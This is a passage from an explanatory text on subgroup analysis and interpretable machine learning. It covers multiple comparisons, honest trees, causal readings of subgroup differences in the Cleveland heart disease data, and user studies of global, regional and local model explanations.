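Suppose the slope for x is 0.5 in both sexes, and x and the noise both have variance 1. With 100 men, the standard error is 0.1, and an estimate of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. With ten women, the standard error is about 0.32, and the same estimate has an interval from −0.1 to 1.1. If a report marks only intervals that exclude zero, x will appear to matter in men but not in women. An analyst who wants to claim that the sexes differ has to test the difference between the two slopes, which is zero here.

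Searching many subgroups adds another problem. If x has no effect in any of 20 separate subgroups and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, one false positive is expected on average. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, lowers the chance of at least one false finding to about 5%, but the test then misses more real effects. Suppose that 5 of the 20 subgroups have a real effect and the ordinary test, with a threshold of 0.05, detects half of them. On average, it will find 2.5 real effects and 0.75 false ones, so almost a quarter of the findings will be false.

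An automatic search makes far more than 20 comparisons. With 39 cut points on each of ten features, a tree-building algorithm tests 390 possible splits before it makes the first one. People also search when they read plots. The heart disease plots have roughly 18 curves for each sex, counting each category of a measurement separately, and the text discusses two features.

Searching for subgroups also exaggerates the effects it finds. The remedy is to find the subgroups on one half of the data and estimate their effects on the other. Suppose the true effect is zero in all 20 subgroups and each estimate from half the data has a standard error of 0.28. The largest of the 20 estimates from the first half will average about 0.53, while the estimate for the same subgroup from the second half will average zero.

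If one random half of the data is used to find the subgroups, the confidence intervals must come from the other half. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens built this separation into their "honest" decision trees in 2016. It makes the intervals about 1.4 times as wide as they would be with all the data. Another random division may produce different subgroups, so repeating the procedure shows how stable they are. Behrens and colleagues show the ten measurements whose coefficients differ most between their two centres, with ordinary confidence intervals, and warn that these intervals do not account for the selection of those ten.

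### Prediction and cause

A feature can be important for predicting an outcome because the outcome causes it. Sristi and colleagues describe a flat ST segment on an electrocardiogram taken during exercise as an indicator of heart disease risk in women aged about 45 and over. Narrowed arteries can cause this flattening, but altering the electrocardiogram would not open them.

Such features can also hide a cause. The Cleveland data include the highest heart rate a patient reached, chest pain during exercise and the number of major vessels visible on an X-ray. If cholesterol narrows the arteries and the narrowing affects these measurements, the cholesterol level may add little to a model that already includes them. The gate for cholesterol could then be closed even if cholesterol has a strong causal effect on heart disease.

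In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) explain when a difference in outcomes between two populations within a subgroup can be read as causal. Their method, DiffSub, looks for a rule that selects similar people from both populations, such as treated and untreated patients, whose outcomes differ strongly between the two. It favours large subgroups and penalises those in which the outcome still depends on the other features. For the difference to be read as causal, every combination of features must occur in both populations. The other conditions depend on how people come to belong to one population or the other.

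| Situation | When the difference is causal |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Always, because chance determines who receives the treatment |
| Observational study | If the features include all common causes of treatment and outcome, and the outcome does not depend on the features within the subgroup |
| Demographic groups, where membership influences features such as income | If the outcome does not depend on the features within the subgroup; the difference is then only the direct effect of membership |
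| Membership acts entirely through the features | Never as a direct effect; a subgroup that meets the condition and still shows a difference is evidence against this assumption |

"Always" in the first row refers to the true difference, so an estimate for a subgroup found by searching still needs separate data. The third row also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the features and the outcome.

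To apply this to cholesterol, an analyst could treat people with high and low levels as the two populations. The study would then be observational. Smoking and family history may well be common causes of cholesterol and heart disease. The original files have fields for both, but neither is among the 14 variables that researchers normally use. The analyst would have to drop the measurements that heart disease affects, since Xu and Vreeken warn against including variables that come after the treatment. Five women over 70 are also too few to cover every combination of the remaining features at both levels of cholesterol.

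The penalty for dependence on other features reduced the error of DiffSub's estimates from 3.77 to 1.73 on a partly artificial benchmark with known treatment effects. Honest trees had an error of 2.33.

Xu and Vreeken's heart disease example shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a subgroup. They report that among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate, men and women had "similarly high" rates of disease, and they relate this to known risk factors. A rule in the paper fits this description: age 36 to 63, cholesterol 235 to 500, and maximum heart rate 156 to 193. In the Cleveland records, 7 of the 31 men and 5 of the 24 women who match the rule had the disease. These rates, 23% and 21%, are similar but low, compared with 55% of all the men and 26% of all the women. They are probably low because a heart that can beat so fast during exercise is usually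 healthy. Xu and Vreeken advise treating all such subgroups as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

### How people understand regional explanations

Few studies have tested whether people can use regional explanations. The most informative is by Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, who asked 160 online participants to predict the output of a model of American house prices. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, all of which multiplied four features by coefficients and added an intercept:

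- Global: one set of coefficients for all houses.
- Regional: one set for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones.
- Incremental: the same two regions, but with the second set shown as changes to the first, and as few changes as possible.
- Local: a new set for every house.

In the incremental version, for instance, a thousand square feet of living area adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. *VINE* similarly treats regional explanations as exceptions to a global rule.

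For each of 30 houses, participants first estimated the model's prediction from the features alone, then estimated again after seeing the explanation, and finally learned the actual prediction. The first estimate shows what they had learned from earlier houses. Its average error was $270,100 with global explanations and $172,600 with the other three kinds. The average errors for the second estimate were $145,100 and $66,000, respectively.

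Local explanations matched the model most closely, with an average deviation of $32,400, compared with $48,500 for regional and $53,800 for incremental ones. But this accuracy did not carry over to new houses. For the larger houses, participants who had learned from either regional format did better than those who had learned from local explanations. The paper reports an advantage of about $105,000, though the averages it prints for this comparison are inconsistent. Incremental explanations were as accurate as regional ones and faster to use. Each estimate took about 47 seconds with them and 56 with regional or local ones. Participants rated all four kinds about equally helpful, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown these differences.

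This is good evidence that two well-chosen regions help people anticipate a model, but it is less clear how far the result extends. Another 336 people failed screening questions on applying the coefficients, so the findings describe people who already understood the format. Even the better groups' first estimates were off by 29% of the average price. Bo and colleagues expect explanations with more regions to be harder to learn, but left this to later research. They also did not test whether participants interpreted the coefficients as causal effects.

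Other studies suggest that people read too much into explanations. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested local and global explanations of a logistic regression and a decision tree, which are simple enough to guarantee that the explanations were correct. It reports that people over-interpret what such explanations leave unspecified. An importance plot, for example, doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect or the feature's spread, and readers can easily make wrong assumptions about both.

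Readers have even more to interpret when groups have no stated rule. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluated tools that group images that a classifier does badly on and leave people to work out what the images have in common. Different people formed different hypotheses about the same group. Even a description that fitted most of the images did not necessarily identify a weakness, because the classifier could do well on other images that fitted it. The same can happen with clusters of Shapley values, so an analyst who names a cluster should check the name against cases outside the cluster.

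Smaller or narrower studies add little evidence about effectiveness. *SUBPLEX* (2020) reports interviews with five data scientists about a visual tool for subpopulations, and was not designed to measure performance. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) asked 55 online workers to pick the five most important features from explanations of two subpopulations in credit data. That task tests the vertical reading, within a group. None of these studies asked people to follow a feature along a continuous context, as readers of the cholesterol curves must.
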